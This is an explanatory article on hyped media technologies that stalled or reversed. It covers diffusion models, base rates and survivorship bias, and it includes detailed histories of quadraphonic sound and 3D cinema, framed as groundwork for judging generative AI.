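# Hyped media technologies that stalled or reversed: base rates, causes and what they imply for generative AI

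## What counts as a hyped media technology that stalled?

In 2010, 3D screenings earned 21 percent of box office revenue in the United States and Canada. By 2017 their share had fallen to 12 percent, according to Display Daily's *MPAA*, a trade-press summary of annual figures from the Motion Picture Association of America, the Hollywood studios' trade body.

Large companies promoted 3D film heavily and were disappointed by the results. The same happened with quadraphonic sound (four-channel home audio from the 1970s), virtual reality headsets, and Google Glass, the spectacles with a small built-in display that Google sold to early users from 2013. A media technology is a device, format or service for recording, delivering, making or experiencing sound, image, text or conversation, so disc formats, headsets and chatbots all qualify. Judging whether generative AI, meaning software that produces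 text, images, sound or video on request, will also disappoint requires a count of how often promoted technologies do. That count needs definitions that lead different people to classify each case the same way.

### Hype, stall, reversal, revival

A media technology is *hyped* if large companies promoted it and there were published forecasts of mass adoption. The definition includes forecasts because falling short means spreading less than people expected.

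A *stall* happens when growth stops well below the level that promoters forecast. A *reversal* is a substantial fall in use, sales or supply from an earlier peak. A *revival* is renewed growth after either of these, often in a changed form. A technology can go through all three or only one. A headset that levels off at 5 percent of homes has stalled but not reversed. The compact disc reached a mass audience before downloads and streaming displaced it, so it reversed without stalling.

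"Well below" and "substantially" are vague. For sales, Chandrasekaran and Tellis's *Getting a Grip on the Saddle* gives a more precise rule. It defines a "saddle" as a long dip in sales after take-off, the sudden early jump in sales that most successful new consumer products show. A dip qualifies if sales fall for at least two years running and reach at least 10 percent below the peak, and it ends when sales pass the old peak. The paper reports 148 saddles among 10 products in 19 countries. On average, they began nine years after take-off, when 30 percent of households owned the product, and lasted eight years, with sales falling by 29 percent. Three years in, an observer could easily have mistaken the dip for a permanent decline. The sample leaves out products that never took off, so it doesn't show how often outright flops recover.

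### Five yardsticks, different verdicts

By that rule, 3D film in North America began to reverse in 2011. Yet the MPAA's *2016 Theatrical Market Statistics Report* (2017) also records that the number of digital 3D screens worldwide rose from 45,546 in 2012 to 87,176 in 2016, mostly because of new screens in Asia. The technology was shrinking by revenue share in one region while its installed equipment grew worldwide. Both can be true because a cinema can own a 3D screen and seldom show 3D films on it.

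Every other measure can mislead in its own way. Unit sales of a durable product eventually fall even if it succeeds, because few first-time buyers remain, and ownership keeps rising as sales fall. Counting households that own the product avoids this problem but treats a headset in a drawer like one in daily use. Active use comes closest to what most people mean by success. It splits into *reach*, how many people use a technology at all, and *intensity*, how often and for how much they use it, which can move in opposite directions. Revenue share depends on prices and on how well everything else is selling.

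The remaining yardstick is the promoters' own forecast, which is unreliable but necessary to define a stall. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects overrun, replied in *Delusions of Success* (2003) to an article on overoptimism by Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He agreed with much of it but argued that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. If promoters inflate their numbers on purpose, a technology can "stall" by missing a target that its own makers never believed. A fair verdict therefore compares the forecast with measured use for the same population and date, and notes who made the forecast and what they stood to gain.

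### The adoption curve and its ceiling

Plot the number of people who have adopted a successful product against time and the result usually looks like a stretched S: slow at first, then steep, then flat. The standard mathematical account comes from Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. In each period,

new adopters = (p + qF)(1 − F)m

Here m is the ceiling, the number of people who will ever adopt. F is the share of them who have already adopted, and 1 − F is the share who have not. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so unprompted in a given period. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest, by word of mouth or example.

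*The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, uses the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a ceiling of 16 million. In year one nobody has bought the unit yet (F = 0), so sales are 0.1 × 16 million = 1.6 million. A tenth of the market then owns one (F = 0.1), so year two sales are (0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1) × 0.9 × 16 million, or about 2.03 million. Sales reach 2.39 million in year three, peak at 2.54 million in year four and then decline, because existing owners have a growing influence but fewer potential buyers remain. If p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and then fall, as they do for blockbuster films.

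Nobody in the model ever gives a product up, so F can only rise. The model can therefore represent a stall, as a low m, but not a reversal of use. Its curve is also smooth, whereas Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997) that sales of new household durables tend to jump at take-off, by over 400 percent on average.

The harder trouble is that a forecast of a stall is a forecast of m, and early sales carry very little information about m. Rearranging the formula makes the reason visible:

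new adopters = (pm + q × adopters so far)(1 − F)

While F is close to zero, the last bracket is close to 1, so early sales depend almost entirely on q and on pm, the number of unprompted buyers at the start. Two invented devices, each with 20,000 unprompted buyers in the first year and q = 0.5, would therefore have nearly the same early sales even if the ceiling were 10 million people for one and 40 million for the other. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a section of an online textbook, puts the average q between 0.38 and 0.53, so 0.5 is an ordinary value.

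| Year | New adopters, ceiling 10 million | New adopters, ceiling 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 67,000 | 67,000 |
| 6 | 146,000 | 150,000 |
| 8 | 310,000 | 333,000 |
| 10 | 609,000 | 725,000 |
| 12 | 1,020,000 | 1,508,000 |
| 14 | 1,260,000 (peak) | 2,859,000 |

Although the ceilings differ fourfold, yearly sales differ by only about 3 percent after six years, a gap that a price cut or strong Christmas sales would hide.

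Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved a formal version of this in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*. They showed that any unbiased estimate of the ceiling m, made after watching n people adopt, has a squared relative error at least of the order of m²/n³. The estimate is worthless until n passes roughly m to the power two-thirds. For a product that spreads almost wholly by imitation, this happens about two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. When more people adopt unprompted, n passes the threshold earlier and the bound matters less. For the two devices in the table, it would stop mattering within a few years. But the proof assumes that the forecaster already knows q and pm, and that the market follows the Bass equation exactly. Real forecasters have neither advantage, so the bound is a best case.

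The imitation rate, by contrast, is easy to learn from early data. Baek and colleagues tested both parts of the argument on real data. When they used Amazon product reviews as a proxy for adoption, errors in the estimated ceiling were consistent with the bound. They also fitted a related model from epidemiology to American flu seasons. About half of the forecasts made two-thirds of the way to the peak missed its size by more than 50 percent. When the researchers supplied the true ceiling, almost 90 percent of forecasts were within 50 percent of the peak's size.

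Fast early growth is evidence about q but only weak evidence about where growth will stop, except that the ceiling cannot be lower than the number of people who have already adopted. Lilien and colleagues advise forecasters to estimate the ceiling, m, from something other than sales data, such as surveys of people's long-term purchase intentions. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* that such surveys tend to overstate what people later buy. They instead asked American adults to rate 65 consumer technologies on qualities such as usefulness, ease and enjoyment. Predictions of ownership from these ratings were off by 12.0 percentage points on average, a modest gain over the 14.4 points for predictions from the product's age alone. The ratings did not help to predict how ownership would change over the following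 three years.

### Gartner's hype cycle

A different curve, the *hype cycle*, gets far more attention in business. Gartner, a technology consultancy, introduced it in 1995, and it has five stages. An Innovation Trigger, such as a breakthrough or a launch, gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, there is more hype than proof. In the Trough of Disillusionment, early adopters report poor performance and returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, others begin to see how to adapt the innovation to their needs. At the Plateau of Productivity, it goes mainstream.

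The vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle measures expectations, as *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) explains, rather than adoption. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) lays the hype curve over the S-curve and places most of the hype curve's rise and fall before adoption begins. A trough of disillusionment is therefore different from a stall. Journalists and investors can lose enthusiasm for a technology that almost nobody has bought yet, or for one whose sales are climbing. Gartner blurs the distinction a little by including use in its descriptions, with product usage rising at the Peak and the technology spreading at the Plateau.

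Shi and Herniman also object that the curve's vertical axis is ill-defined, since it sometimes represents "expectation" and sometimes "visibility". Researchers looking for hype cycles have had to use countable substitutes, such as patents, news stories or web searches. The curve also has no branch for a technology that never climbs out of the trough, although Gartner grants that some innovations "fall off along the way". Placing a technology in the trough therefore doesn't show how likely it is to recover. Estimating that requires counting how many technologies recovered and how many did not.

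### Counting past cases

The standard example of such counting comes from Kahneman, who in the 1970s led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. About a year in, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox realised that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. The book took eight more years, and the schools never used it.

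Nobody on the team had lied, and Fox had known the relevant facts all along. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the team's estimate an *inside view*, a forecast based on the plan and the particulars of the case. The *outside view* starts from a *reference class*, the set of past cases with which the new one is compared, and its *base rate*, the share of those cases in which a given outcome occurred. Here the class was other curriculum teams and the base rate of failure was 40 percent. The forecaster starts from that figure and adjusts it for what is special about the case. Kahneman and Lovallo had argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people habitually skip the outside view because they see their own problem as unique.

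Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and says the method works if the reference class is properly chosen. Most of the argument is about how to choose that class. Virtual reality headsets could be grouped with games consoles, home video formats or all consumer electronics, and each class may have a different base rate.

Borrowing from finished cases can still work very well. In the spring of 2020, Baek and colleagues forecast COVID-19 infections for American regions where the epidemic was at an early stage. They estimated the ceiling on infections in regions that had already peaked and applied it to similar regions that had not. Their long-range errors were much smaller than when they fitted each region on its own data.

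A base rate can be wrong even for a sensible class of technologies if it mishandles *censored cases*, whose final outcome is not yet known when the count is made. A headset that went on sale three years ago and still sells modestly has neither stalled nor spread. Suppose that of 20 hyped technologies, 8 have stalled, 7 have spread and 5 are undecided. The stall rate is then between 40 percent (if all five go on to spread) and 65 percent (if none does). Dropping the five gives a single figure, 53 percent, but assumes that the undecided cases will turn out like the decided ones, and slow starters are probably different. Chandrasekaran and Tellis handle the problem by giving each unfinished sales series some probability that the event being studied will never happen and some that it has not happened yet.

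*Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that leaves out the cases that failed. Business researchers, relying mainly on databases of companies that still existed, once believed that the pioneer, the first company to sell a new kind of product, kept a large and lasting advantage, with an average market share of 29 percent. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used published records on some 500 brands in 50 product categories to include companies that had failed. They found that almost half of the pioneers had failed and that the average share was much lower.

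Forecasts built on the Bass model are open to the same mistake. Lilien and colleagues warn that most published values of the model's parameters, p and q, come from products that succeeded, and that little is known about the sales patterns of products that failed. Someone who forecasts sales of a new headset from the DVD player's sales curve is assuming that the headset will catch on.

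## Why did quadraphonic sound fail despite industry backing?

Such forecasts leave out failures like quadraphonic sound, or quad. It used four channels of music instead of stereo's two, each with its own speaker in a corner of the living room. *'Q' Sound Far Ahead In Japan and U.S* (1974), a survey by the American music-trade weekly Billboard, reported that promoters of one version predicted every record made in Japan would have four channels by 1984. American manufacturers expected to sell over $100 million worth of quad equipment in 1974. By about 1977 the major record labels had abandoned it.

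### Four channels in a two-channel groove

A stereo record player's stylus moves in two independent directions as it follows the groove, and each direction carries one channel. Fitting four channels into the same groove took ingenuity, and the companies disagreed about how to do it.

*Matrix* systems mixed the four channels down to two before cutting the record, and a decoder in the buyer's home tried to separate them again. CBS Records launched SQ, which it shared with Sony, in 1971, and the Japanese hi-fi maker Sansui launched QS the same year. Two signals cannot fully determine four. If the left-hand signal, the sum of left front and left rear, is 10 at some instant, a decoder cannot tell from that alone whether the two channels were 7 and 3 or 4 and 6. SQ and QS shifted some of the waves by a quarter of a cycle to help the decoder separate the channels, but sound still leaked between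 the speakers.

*Quadraphonic* (Tillett, 1974), a progress report for the American magazine Audio, says that the simplest SQ decoder separated left from right well but front from rear poorly, so a singer at front centre also came out of both rear speakers. More expensive "logic" decoders adjusted the channels from moment to moment to suppress this leakage. The best achieved 20 decibels of separation between front and rear, so the leaked sound had a tenth of the amplitude of the intended sound.

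The *discrete* system, CD-4, came from JVC in Japan, with RCA as its American partner, and kept all four channels. On each side, left and right, the groove carried the sum of front and rear as ordinary audible sound. It also carried their difference on a signal at about 30 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. A circuit called a demodulator then recovered the originals:

front = (sum + difference) / 2

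rear = (sum − difference) / 2

If the front signal is 7 and the rear signal is 3, their sum is 10 and their difference is 4. Half of 10 plus 4 gives back the 7, and half of 10 minus 4 gives back the 3. An ordinary stereo player reproduced only the sums, so its owner heard all the music but couldn't tell which instruments were meant to be in front and which behind.

CD-4's precision made it fragile. Long (1997), in *Audio Technology Follies*, called it the most trouble-prone of the major systems, partly because ordinary cartridges could wear away the ultrasonic signal. The composer Wendy Carlos, who cut albums with JVC's equipment, found it noisy and delicate, but often good when treated with care. Sources disagree about how fast the discs wore out. TechRadar's *The forgotten kit of home cinema #6* gives them only a few plays, while a Stereophile writer gets consistent quad sound from battered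 copies with a cartridge made for CD-4.

A stereo owner who wanted quad had to add two speakers, two channels of amplification and a decoder. The CD-4 format required a demodulator as the decoder and a special cartridge for the player. In 1974 an average system cost about $1,200 in Britain, according to Billboard's survey, and a basic one cost $750 to $900 in Sweden. Most quad albums in Canada listed at $8.29, a dollar more than stereo albums.

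An SQ decoder could not decode CD-4's ultrasonic signal, and SQ records had no such signal for a CD-4 demodulator to use. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, an early economic analysis of markets with network effects, used quad discs as an example of hardware that cannot share software. The formats were only partly incompatible, though, because either kind of record still played in ordinary stereo on equipment made for the other.

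### From launch to clearance sale

Vanguard Records sold a few quad tapes in 1969, and RCA announced a quad version of the 8-track cartridge in 1970. CD-4 discs went on sale in Japan in June 1971 and in the United States in May 1972. By mid-1973 Warner Bros., Elektra and Atlantic had joined RCA in backing CD-4, while EMI in Britain supported SQ. Decca and the Polygram group, whose choice could have tipped the British market, committed to neither.

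Some early sales figures looked healthy, but shopkeepers told Billboard that quad sold poorly. Americans spent $6 million on quad tapes in 1972 and $12 million in 1973, and CBS reported another $6 million from SQ records and tapes in 1973. Sam Sniderman, who ran a Canadian record chain, called quad sales "infinitesimal" and said he would lose money if he employed one person per store to sell quad records. In Sweden a typical title sold 50 to 100 copies. About a year earlier, Billboard had found that one of Tokyo's main record shops sold at most 30 quad records a month.

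The catalogue was thin as well. In mid-1974 Tillett counted 360 SQ, 160 QS and fewer than 30 CD-4 releases on the American market, although his editor added that a JVC list showed 188 in CD-4. *Quadraphonic Stereo*, an entry in the engineering-history wiki ETHW, puts the total for 1974 at only 400 albums.

Sales figures for quad discs overstate how many people listened in quad. Because CD-4 discs played on any stereo, RCA at first issued some albums only in that format, at the stereo price. One was an Elvis Presley double album that sold over a million copies, mostly from beside the cash register, according to an RCA spokesman in Billboard's *'Q' Double Inventory Woe; Labels Weigh SQ vs CD-4* (1973). Most of those buyers almost certainly did not own a quad system.

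In 1975 labels began to drop quad, and shops sold off quad equipment at a discount. RCA, JVC and CBS all showed improved equipment at an audio engineers' conference that November, even though Traiman (1975), in *Don't Send Flowers; 'Q' Alive & Kicking At AES*, noted what seemed "a concerted effort within the industry to bury quad". Quad lasted in Japan until the early 1980s.

### How expectations can sink a product

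A product has a *network effect* if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or as more content is made for it. Quad had one because households wanted the equipment only if there would be quad records to play on it, and labels wanted to make those records only if enough households had the equipment.

In a hypothetical market, a million identical households are each considering a quad system that costs $400 more than stereo. Each household values every quad album released at $1, and labels release one album for every 1,000 households that own the system. If every household expects all the others to buy, each expects 1,000 albums, worth $1,000 to it, so they all buy and the albums appear. If every household expects none of the others to buy, each expects no albums, so none of them buys and no albums appear. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. The tipping point is 400,000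 owners, at which point labels release the 400 albums needed to justify the extra $400.

Now divide the same households evenly among rival systems that cannot play one another's albums in quad.

| Rival systems | Albums per system if all households buy | Value to each household | Total owners needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $1,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 500 | $500 | 800,000 |
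| 3 | 333 | $333 | 1,200,000 (more than exist) |

With two systems, quad can still succeed, but only if four households in five buy. With three, it fails even if everyone is optimistic.

The example leaves out one option that quad labels had. Because quad discs played in stereo, a label could have issued all its records in quad and waited for equipment sales to catch up. RCA tried this with its single-version policy, but record shops undermined it. In Billboard's 1973 survey of 59 important dealers, 64 percent stocked quad records only in special displays, where customers looking for an ordinary stereo album would miss them. RCA was soon considering separate stereo and quad versions. Most other labels already charged about a dollar extra for quad.

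### Postrel's explanation

The standard economic account of the failure is Postrel's *Competing Networks and Proprietary Standards* (1990). It starts from a model in Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), in which a new product faces an *installed base* of people who already own the old one. For quad, this was every household with a stereo. When a market changes over gradually, incompatibility hurts the first people to switch the most, because they own the new equipment while there is still little to play on it. Everybody may therefore wait, even if all would be better off switching together. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

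Postrel argues that rivalry made this worse. Because the systems were incompatible, none built up enough users. Each sponsor also launched before its technology was ready, afraid that a competitor would establish the standard first. Consumers and retailers came to expect failure, and that expectation became self-fulfilling.

Trade press reports support the charge that quadraphonic systems were launched too early. In June 1973, two years after SQ went on sale, Billboard reported that the logic decoders needed for even a "sense" of direction from the rear speakers were only just reaching shops in any number. CD-4 was short of cutting lathes at the time, and RCA had released some poor pressings. In May 1974, two years after it first showed the discs, RCA was still announcing a new vinyl compound and its own line of players under $500 (Billboard, 1974). The best SQ decoder the journalist Ralph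 Hodges had heard, according to his *Will Quadraphonics Rise Again?* (1977), did not arrive until 1977. It cost $2,150, and by then few labels were still making records for it.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, treat quad as a case of "splintering", in which several small networks fail where one large one would have succeeded. Their other examples include fax machines, which were incompatible and stalled for over a century until the industry agreed on a standard in the late 1970s. They admit that economists have done little theoretical work on splintering, so the idea rests mostly on case studies.

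### What a single standard would not have fixed

Postrel's account explains why quad could fail even if people liked it. The account doesn't show that they liked quad enough for a single standard to have saved it, and some of the evidence suggests they didn't.

Tape is the simplest check on whether the format war was the main reason quadraphonic sound failed. The war was about records. Quad 8-track cartridges gave each channel its own track and had no rival coding systems, yet they disappeared along with the records, and most releases had stopped by the end of 1976. If the war had been the main problem, cartridges should have lasted longer. The evidence is imperfect, because a label that gave up on quad records had less reason to pay for quad mixes at all.

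In Japan, the electronics industry association recognised CD-4, SQ and regular matrix (the family that includes QS) as standards in 1972. Shops mixed the discs in the same racks, several manufacturers sold equipment that handled all of them, and record companies put out over 1,000 quad releases in three years. Quad lasted longer there than in America, as one would expect from Postrel's argument, but it didn't replace stereo.

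A receiver that handles every system is an example of what the historian of technology Jeffrey Tang calls a "gateway" in *Sound Decisions* (2004). In his example, the 33-rpm LP and RCA's 45-rpm disc both survived because a cheap adaptor let one player handle both. Quad's gateway was expensive. Pioneer's QX-949, which decoded both SQ and CD-4, listed at $949 in Canada. In the invented example above, a universal receiver that cost $100 more would still have rescued quad, because each household could have played all 1,000 albums. According to the dealers in Billboard's survey, most buyers didn't know which system their quad records used, so confusion over formats probably kept fewer customers away than the shortage of records did.

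Long, who covered the period as an audio journalist, also blames the industry's infighting, but he gives more weight to its failure to learn how to use four channels. He thinks the companies were so busy arguing about how to deliver the channels that they never studied how people hear sounds from the side, and that producers never learned to use the rear speakers well. Stereophile similarly complains that most labels put the listener in the middle of a ring of instruments instead of recreating the space of a concert hall. The small audience may partly explain the bad mixes, since a label has little reason to spend studio time on records that sell 100 copies.

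Some experts doubted that even a good mix was worth the money. Dr. Steinhausen, a former vice president of the classical label DGG, wrote in 1972 that two channels could convey the music of a concert hall perfectly well, and that many people considered a little ambience from the rear "out of all proportion to the expense involved". Tillett, who quoted him, thought that later recordings had answered the objection. Both relied on their own listening, which doesn't establish what an ordinary buyer would have heard.

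The recession of 1973 to 1975 is a weaker explanation. Quad had been on the market since 1970, so it did not begin as a response to falling sales in those years, as *Quadraphonic sound*, a blog post by the hi-fi maker PS Audio, presents it. It was also far behind forecasts before the downturn could have mattered much. In June 1973 Jeff Berkowitz, a manager at Panasonic, told Billboard that quad should make up about 70 percent of the audio business by the end of the year. That year it made up about 2 percent of aftermarket car sound systems in the United States. The slump did hurt quad in Britain, where expensive quad systems were the first to suffer when audio sales fell in 1974, but quad had grown little there before then.

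### Why stereo succeeded

Stereo records arrived in 1958 with many of the same handicaps as quad. The equipment cost almost twice as much as before, according to ETHW, and owners were satisfied with what they had. Stereo was also less compatible with existing equipment than quad was. Long recalls that heavy mono pickups ruined stereo grooves, so labels had to press every title in both versions. Gimmick records sold best at first, judging by a November 1958 trade headline in Furmanek's *The First Year of Stereo Records*, a chronology compiled from magazines of the time. Stereo still succeeded, so high prices, duplicate stock and gimmick records were not enough to make a new audio format fail.

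Unlike quad, stereo had a single groove format. Its start was similar to quad's, though, as Ralph Wight's account in *I See What You Mean!* shows (Wight, 1975). Wight ran the relevant division of Westrex, an American maker of recording equipment. In August 1957 an RCA manager warned Westrex that European companies were close to launching a rival stereo disc. Westrex had only two handmade cutting heads and a test pickup made of two cartridges taped together. It rushed them out anyway, but to engineers rather than shops. On August 26 it invited all the interested companies to a single session in Hollywood, where Arthur Haddy of London-Decca played records made by the rival method.

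Both methods sounded excellent. The European one recorded one channel by moving the stylus sideways and the other by moving it up and down. The vertical channel picked up more rumble from the turntable. The Westrex "45/45" method tilted both directions by 45 degrees, so the two channels behaved alike. The engineers preferred it, and the American record industry's trade association adopted it on December 27, 1957. The first stereo albums for the public followed in March 1958, and the big labels joined that summer. *I Remember Mono* (1978), a memoir in Stereo Review, reports that the magazine's equipment directory for 1958 listed no stereo amplifiers, while the next year's listed about thirty models of amplifier and preamplifier.

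This looks like strong support for Postrel, but going from one channel to two may also be a bigger improvement than going from two to four. Wight remembers that the firmest sceptic in the Hollywood room stood up after three or four turns of the stereo record and said "I see what you mean." Wight was selling the system and had put the sceptics in the best seats. Even so, Tillett, who was enthusiastic about quad, admitted that its first public matrix demonstration was "hardly an unqualified success". Stereo also takes only one extra speaker, in front of the listener, while quad takes two more behind. One standard probably would have given quad more records and a longer life, but it's much less likely that it would have made quad the successor to stereo.

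### Surround music after quad

Many homes did eventually get rear speakers, but for films. In the 1990s, videos and laser discs came with Dolby's surround system, which used a matrix similar to that of quad records. Households that would not rearrange the furniture for music did so for films, whose makers had obvious uses for sounds from behind, so living-room layout can't have been an absolute barrier. It still mattered, though. Scientific American's *Is surround-sound for music and home theater on its way out?* (2014) reported that buyers were turning from multi-speaker systems to single sound bars, and criticized the lack of ideas for using the extra channels in music.

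Surround music got another chance around 2000 with two high-quality disc formats, SACD and DVD-Audio. Like the quad formats, they were incompatible rivals, so it is unclear whether the split or weak demand kept them from displacing the ordinary CD. Reissues of old quad albums are a better test of demand, because their channels are fully separate and they need no 1970s decoder. Rhino Records, which began its quad series with two limited-edition DVDs in 2009, now releases four-channel albums on standard Blu-ray discs, and Dutton Vocalion in England issues them on SACD. The heads of both programmes told Stereophile that the market was viable but niche. However, these are fifty-year-old albums sold to enthusiasts, and new releases by current stars might do better.

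Streaming removes most of the remaining obstacles, because listeners don't have to buy speakers, pick a format or find the right rack in a shop. Since 2021 Apple Music has offered mixes in Dolby Atmos, which can place sounds all around the listener, at no extra charge and through ordinary headphones. But the service plays the Atmos version automatically on many headphones, so the number of Atmos plays is a poor measure of demand for surround sound, just as RCA's million Elvis albums were a poor measure of demand for quad.

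## Why has 3D film boomed and faded more than once?

Cinemas buy the equipment for 3D film, so viewers only have to pay a little more for a ticket and wear glasses. Network effects were therefore a much smaller obstacle than for quadraphonic sound, which required households to buy equipment before there was much to play on it. 3D film reached a mass audience in the 1950s and again around 2010, but lost it both times. A smaller boom in the early 1980s also faded.

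### How cinemas showed 3D

Each eye sees the world from a slightly different position, and the brain uses the difference to judge depth. In 1838 Charles Wheatstone used this effect in the stereoscope, a viewer that showed each eye a separate image. A 3D film does the same with moving pictures, and the glasses let each eye see only the picture meant for it.

Hollywood's first 3D boom began with *Bwana Devil*, a low-budget adventure film that opened in November 1952. Studios made about 50 3D features by 1955. Releases peaked in 1953 and soon crashed, according to Stephen Follows, who analyses film-industry data. Cinemas ran two projectors at once, one for each eye, and polarising filters on the projectors and glasses kept the two images separate. Cinemas normally alternated between their two projectors to avoid a break between reels, so 3D films had to stop for reel changes. If one projector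 slipped out of step, the picture became painful to watch. In September 1953 Twentieth Century-Fox launched CinemaScope, a very wide picture that it advertised as "the modern miracle you see without glasses".

The boom of the early 1980s was smaller, with perhaps 15 to 20 films. Many were cheap horror or adventure films, and the best known were sequels such as *Friday the 13th Part III* (1982) and *Jaws 3-D* (1983). The usual method put both pictures on one strip of film, one above the other, and a special lens overlaid them on the screen. They could no longer fall out of sync, but each got only half the frame and much less light.

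The third boom relied on digital projectors, which flash the left-eye and right-eye pictures alternately, more than a hundred times a second. In the most common system, a filter in front of the lens switches the polarisation in time with the pictures. Disney's animated *Chicken Little* (2005) was an early digital 3D release, but the boom began with James Cameron's *Avatar*, which opened on December 18, 2009. By then engineers had solved most of the projection problems of the 1950s, but viewers still had to wear glasses that dimmed the picture.

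### The rise and fall after *Avatar*

In 2008, 3D showings brought in only 2 percent of box office revenue in the United States and Canada. The table covers later years and counts only tickets for 3D showings, not 2D tickets for the same films. The figures for 2009 to 2013 come from the Motion Picture Association's *2013 Theatrical statistics summary*. For 2017, the receipts come from Display Daily and the screen count comes from the Motion Picture Association's *2021 THEME Report*. The last column divides receipts by screens.

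| Year | 3D receipts, US and Canada | Share of box office | 3D screens | Receipts per 3D screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1.1 billion | 10% | 3,548 | $310,000 |
| 2010 | $2.2 billion | 21% | 8,505 | $259,000 |
| 2011 | $1.8 billion | 18% | 13,860 | $130,000 |
| 2013 | $1.8 billion | 16% | 15,782 | $114,000 |
| 2017 | $1.3 billion | 12% | 16,978 | $77,000 |

Studios released 45 3D films in 2011, up from 26 the year before, according to Researchscape, a survey company. Receipts still fell, partly because there wasn't another *Avatar*, which earned about $760 million in North America, 83 percent of it from 3D. The extra films and more than 5,000 extra screens didn't make up the difference.

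The film historian Kristin Thompson (2019) recalls in *3D in 2019* that some people in the industry had predicted that most or even all films would eventually come out in 3D. In 2012 the research firm Mintel made a more cautious forecast, that 3D would settle at between 25 and 33 percent of British box office revenue, but Follows found that the share was 3.6 percent in 2023. The British public had been warier. In a YouGov poll of almost 3,000 Britons a couple of years after *Avatar*, only 17 percent disagreed that 3D films were "a phase that will pass".

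Worldwide, the reversal came later. Receipts from 3D films stayed above $8 billion for three years and then fell by 20 percent to $6.7 billion in 2018, according to TheWrap's *How Disney Blockbusters Boost a Fizzling 3D Format*. The Motion Picture Association later revised that figure to $6.8 billion and put 2019 at $6.5 billion, or 15 percent of the global box office. In 2021, when many cinemas were closed for part of the year, 3D earned $1.4 billion, or 7 percent. Closures hurt 2D films as well, so 3D's share probably fell because there were fewer new 3D films. North American cinemas got nine that year, compared with 33 in 2019.

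### What the industry gained from 3D

A cinema needed a digital projector to show the new 3D films, so *Avatar* gave owners a reason to replace their film projectors. North America had 7,736 digital screens in 2009 and 39,824 in 2013. The industry's interest in 3D faded well before cinemas finished converting. Between 2011 and 2013, North American cinemas converted 12,355 more screens to digital but added only 1,922 3D screens.

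The surcharge was less profitable for cinemas than it looked. A 3D ticket cost about $3 more than an ordinary one, according to Live Science's *3-D Movies Boost Headaches, Not Enjoyment*. The owner of a small cinema in the Midwest told Thompson he had refused to convert because about 50 cents of a proposed $2 surcharge would have gone to the company that supplied the 3D system, and the distributor would have taken a percentage of the rest. He also expected a family of four that paid $8 extra for tickets to spend $8 less on snacks, which cinemas depend on for their profits.

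Larger screens were a better deal for cinema owners than 3D. Cinemas charge extra for IMAX and similar auditoriums, which often have reclining seats and better sound, and pay no fee for 3D glasses. IMAX grew from 299 screens worldwide in 2007 to 1,302 in September 2017. In 2017 the company announced that it would cut back on 3D, citing the success of Christopher Nolan's war film *Dunkirk* in 2D. Large-screen films that needed no glasses had also competed with 3D in 1953.

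Studios made things worse with hurried conversions. A studio can shoot a film in 2D and have technicians create a second viewpoint afterwards, shot by shot. Cameron said that a good conversion took two to four months and that nobody would add that time to a big film's schedule, according to David Bordwell's website, a film-studies site to which Thompson contributes. Warner Bros. dropped the 3D version of the first *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows* film because it had too little time. Thompson thinks shoddy early conversions persuaded some viewers that only films shot in 3D were worth seeing.

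### What viewers chose and what cinemas offered

Low 3D receipts could mean that people didn't want 3D, or that cinemas had stopped showing it at convenient times. Thompson found plenty of evidence of inconvenient scheduling in the United States. Two weeks after *Incredibles 2* opened in 2018, her local multiplex in Madison, Wisconsin, was showing it 17 times a day in 2D and once in 3D, at 8 in the morning. She was the only person at the 3D showing, and a family behind her in the queue bought tickets for the 2D showing that started ten minutes later. On one Saturday in January 2019 she counted 375 showings in 2D and eight in 3D in Chicago, though she notes that cinemas show fewer 3D films during awards season.

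According to a multiplex employee, distributors usually required some 3D showings in a film's opening week, after which the cinema could drop them if they sold badly. A small fall in demand can then become a large one. If a few people switch to 2D, the cinema moves 3D to worse times, and even people who prefer 3D end up buying 2D tickets.

A shortage of seats can also raise 3D's share of receipts. 3D accounted for 53 percent of worldwide receipts during the opening weekend of *Avengers: Endgame* in April 2019. The figure was 36 percent for *The Lion King* that summer, which didn't sell out worldwide in the same way. TheWrap suggests that some *Endgame* fans may have bought 3D tickets because no other seats were left.

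Demand does seem to have fallen first in North America. Cinemas and studios were still expanding 3D in 2011, so a shortage of showings can't explain that year's drop. 3D's share of a film's takings also shrank, from 83 percent for *Avatar* to 32 percent for Pixar's *Brave* in summer 2012. Worldwide, 3D showings earned 59 percent of 3D films' takings in 2012 and 34 percent in 2018. By then cinemas in some countries were cutting 3D showings, so the 2018 figure probably exaggerates how far viewers had turned against 3D.

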